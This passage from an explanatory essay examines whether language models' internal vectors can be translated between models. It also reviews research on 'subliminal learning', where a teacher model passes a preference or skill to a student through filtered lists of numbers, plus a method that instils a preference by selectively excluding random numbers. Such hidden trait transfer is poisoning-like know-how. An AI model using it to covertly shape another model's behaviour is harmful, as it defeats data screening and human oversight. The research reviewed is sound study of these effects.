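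The network then translated the source's vectors for 20 new questions. A translation counted as correct if the closest of the target's own 20 vectors was the one for the same question. Chance accuracy was 5 per cent. Between the left-to-right models, 45 to 50 per cent of translations were correct, but from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 only 5 per cent were. Translation networks with random weights scored 5 to 15 per cent.

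In a harder test, Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether a translated vector could change what the target model wrote. He gave the target the prompt "Answer:", replaced the vector at the last position with the translated one, and let the model write up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target's vector for its own text was closest to its vector for the source question. In the control trials, the target received the translation of a different question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, and none of the 30 controls did. Cárdenas Piepereit could not determine why no trials from Qwen2 or Phi-3 to Mistral succeeded, even though translations into Mistral's vectors had been as accurate as the others.

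The one positive result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs). The 30 trials used only ten questions, three times each, so they are not fully independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate. Phi-3 also rarely answered the question. It produced text about the area of a triangle for "What is the square of 9?" and text about animals' legs for a question about the wheels of a bicycle. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle passed between the models but not its content. A simpler explanation is that the translation lost detail and preserved only the general subject.

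### What a failed transfer means

The failures with Mistral and FLAN-T5 aren't evidence against medium independence, because all four models ran on ordinary digital hardware and the medium never changed. Medium independence implies that other hardware could carry out Mistral's computation, not that Mistral can use Qwen2's states.

Even two computers with the same kind of chip can encode the same number differently. One may store its most significant byte first and the other last. If a programmer copies the four bytes that encode 1 from one computer to the other without reversing their order, the second computer reads them as 16,777,216.

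The same can happen with directions in a residual stream. Suppose two models both have features for "Texas" and "oil". In the first, "Texas" has the direction (1, 0) and "oil" has (0, 1). In the second, "Texas" has (0, 1) and "oil" has (−1, 0). Five units of "Texas" in the first model are (5, 0), which in the second model represents −5 units of "oil" and no "Texas". Rotating the vector by 90 degrees gives (0, 5), which represents five units of "Texas" in the second model. The two models could be performing the same computation on differently encoded vehicles. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting transformers are larger examples. Those that followed the same procedure had different architectures and weights, but their representations approximately matched after a linear transformation.

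A transfer can also fail because the models perform different computations. If they use different circuits, as GPT-2 and Pythia do for the sentence about Mary and John, a state that matters in one may have no counterpart in the other. We can't tell whether the encoding or the computation differs just because we failed to learn a translation from a limited set of questions.

### What a successful map shows

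Success is hard to interpret too, because Cárdenas Piepereit's translation network is non-linear, and much of the success may come from the network's own computation rather than from similarity between the two models. The network might classify a question by subject from Qwen2's vector and produce a typical Phi-3 vector for that subject. If the 20 test questions had covered ten subjects, with two questions on each, such a network would have been right half the time, about as often as the real one was. The comparison with random translation networks shows that training the network mattered, but not what it learned. A better control would be to train it on vectors from a source model with random weights. If the translations were still accurate, they would not be evidence that the two trained models encode questions in similar ways.

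Several papers have used linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models. Researchers add these vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes a method for mapping them from small models to larger ones. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model answer in another language also worked in a 9-billion-parameter one after mapping. Sparse autoencoders, networks that divide activations into large sets of features, did not transfer without further training. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) derived its map from the vectors that models use to score the tokens in their vocabulary. With this map, steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had mostly similar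 effects in one with 8 billion.

It matters what researchers fit the map to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses neutral text without any labels for the concepts it later tests, so the map can't have learned to produce those concepts on demand. Its method also shows that written and read vectors need different translations. Suppose M maps states of model A to states of model B, and N maps them back, ignoring constant terms. A steering vector s from A becomes M s in B. A probe in A reads a state by taking its dot product with a vector w, and replacing that state with its estimate from B gives

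w · (N h_B) = (Nᵀ w) · h_B

so the probe becomes Nᵀ w. The two translations are the same if the map is a pure rotation, but not in general.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) restricts the map more tightly, essentially to rotations, which it fits to some concepts and tests on others. Its controls are random directions and rotations fitted to mismatched concepts. It concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This is better evidence of a shared structure than success with a non-linear network. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out, however, that a transfer tests what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two models' representations are identical.

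### A preference in a list of numbers

In all these experiments, researchers had to build the translation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a preference to another model without such a translation, through text unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They told a model, the "teacher", that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies without mentioning the animal, and asked the student to name its favourite animal. When the animal was the wolf, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that mentioned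 wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent.

The effect was fragile. The student had been trained with a standard instruction that begins "You are Qwen", and when Nief and colleagues left this out of the test, the 50.4 per cent fell to 12.9 per cent. They had used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. The effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. But Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced it in a small Pythia model while training all the weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

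Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between copies of one base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and trained students on its answers. The letter-counting score of a student with the same base model rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. A Nemotron student scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

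### Why the base model matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this with steering vectors. Telling the teacher that it loves owls shifts its activations in roughly one direction. The shift makes the teacher favour owls and, for reasons specific to that model, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can learn to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which makes it favour owls too.

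A simplified calculation shows why the weights matter. Suppose that a shift towards "owl" changes the score of each number n by p_n in the teacher and by q_n in the student, measured relative to the average change. The teacher will write numbers with a positive p_n slightly more often. Training then moves the student's activations in directions that favour those numbers, and q_n measures how far each such direction also points towards "owl". For small changes, the student's preference for owls changes roughly in proportion to

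Σ_n p_n q_n

If teacher and student share a base model, p_n and q_n are equal, so the sum consists of squares and can't be negative. With three numbers and values of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the sum is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. If a different student has the values 0, 0.1 and −0.1, the sum is 0 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0. That student may learn the numbers just as well, but it won't learn to prefer owls.

Blank and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they gave the teacher the vector instead of the instruction, the preference did pass. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the effect. They also compared Qwen with OLMo, another family of open models. Steering OLMo towards a trait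 made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written under that trait's influence.

A single steering vector doesn't explain everything that passes from teacher to student. The best one that Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters reached only 48.8 per cent. Steering with it produced no correct answers when the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training data, while the student got 11.1 per cent of these right.

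### Transfer between different models

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights so that they share the structures that turn a bias into a change in output. Tang and colleagues show that this requirement is too strong. They trained thousands of students on numbers and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

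| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training texts in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model therefore makes a large difference, but it is not necessary. This fits the simplified calculation, since the side effects in two models can be partly alike by chance or because the models learned from similar text.

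The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from numbers. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities are much more closely related to the preference than a list of numbers is, because they include probabilities for animal names. Removing these from training sharply reduced the transfer in the cases that Tang and colleagues tested.

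### Whether the information belongs to the signal or the pair

Shannon's measure relates a signal to its source, so a signal can carry information even if only one kind of reader can use it. If teachers that love owls write 412 a little more often than other teachers, a statistician with enough samples from both could work out which kind of teacher wrote a long file of numbers, without needing a model that can acquire the preference. Part of the signal in Pythia is a simple difference in frequencies like this. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, ignoring their order, and these still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer. In OLMo they produced only 5 to 36 per cent, so the signal there depends more on how the numbers are arranged. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers found that most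 of the transfer comes from the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens.

A student from another model family receives the same file, with the same information about the teacher, but its own weights don't connect 412 with owls. Whether the file changes a student's preference therefore depends on both the file and the student.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced the effect without a teacher. They generated about 20,000 lists of random numbers and calculated how training on each number would affect a small Llama model's preference for elephants. Then they trained the model on the lists without having it learn from the 27 per cent of numbers that would most reduce this preference. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17 to 80 per cent, whereas excluding numbers at random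 left it at about 20. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models trained in the same way from different random starting points.

Those lists can't carry information about a model that loved elephants, because no such model wrote them. They do carry information about Long and Paulo's choice of animal, since a different choice would have excluded different numbers. But to encode that choice, the researchers first had to calculate how this particular model would respond to each number.

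These cases fit poorly with the view that causes produce their effects by transmitting information. The owl teacher's file gives both students the same information about the teacher, but only one comes to prefer owls. Illari can give the same reply as for the gate, since an unbroken chain leads from the instruction through the numbers to each student's weights. But then the difference between the students comes from the weights they had before training, not from how much information reached them.

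Part of a signal's strength can still be independent of which model is trained on it. Tang and colleagues used copies of one Pythia model from 13 stages of its training, each as both teacher and student. They predicted most of the variation in transfer by multiplying one factor for the teacher by another for the student, with a correction for how close the two stages were. Numbers from some teachers therefore worked better on nearly all the students, including some at later stages than the teacher. But all these students were versions of one model. A researcher would have to test a file of numbers on another model, or a closely related one, to find out whether it will change that model's preferences, because someone who only read the file or trained an unrelated model on it could easily miss the effect.
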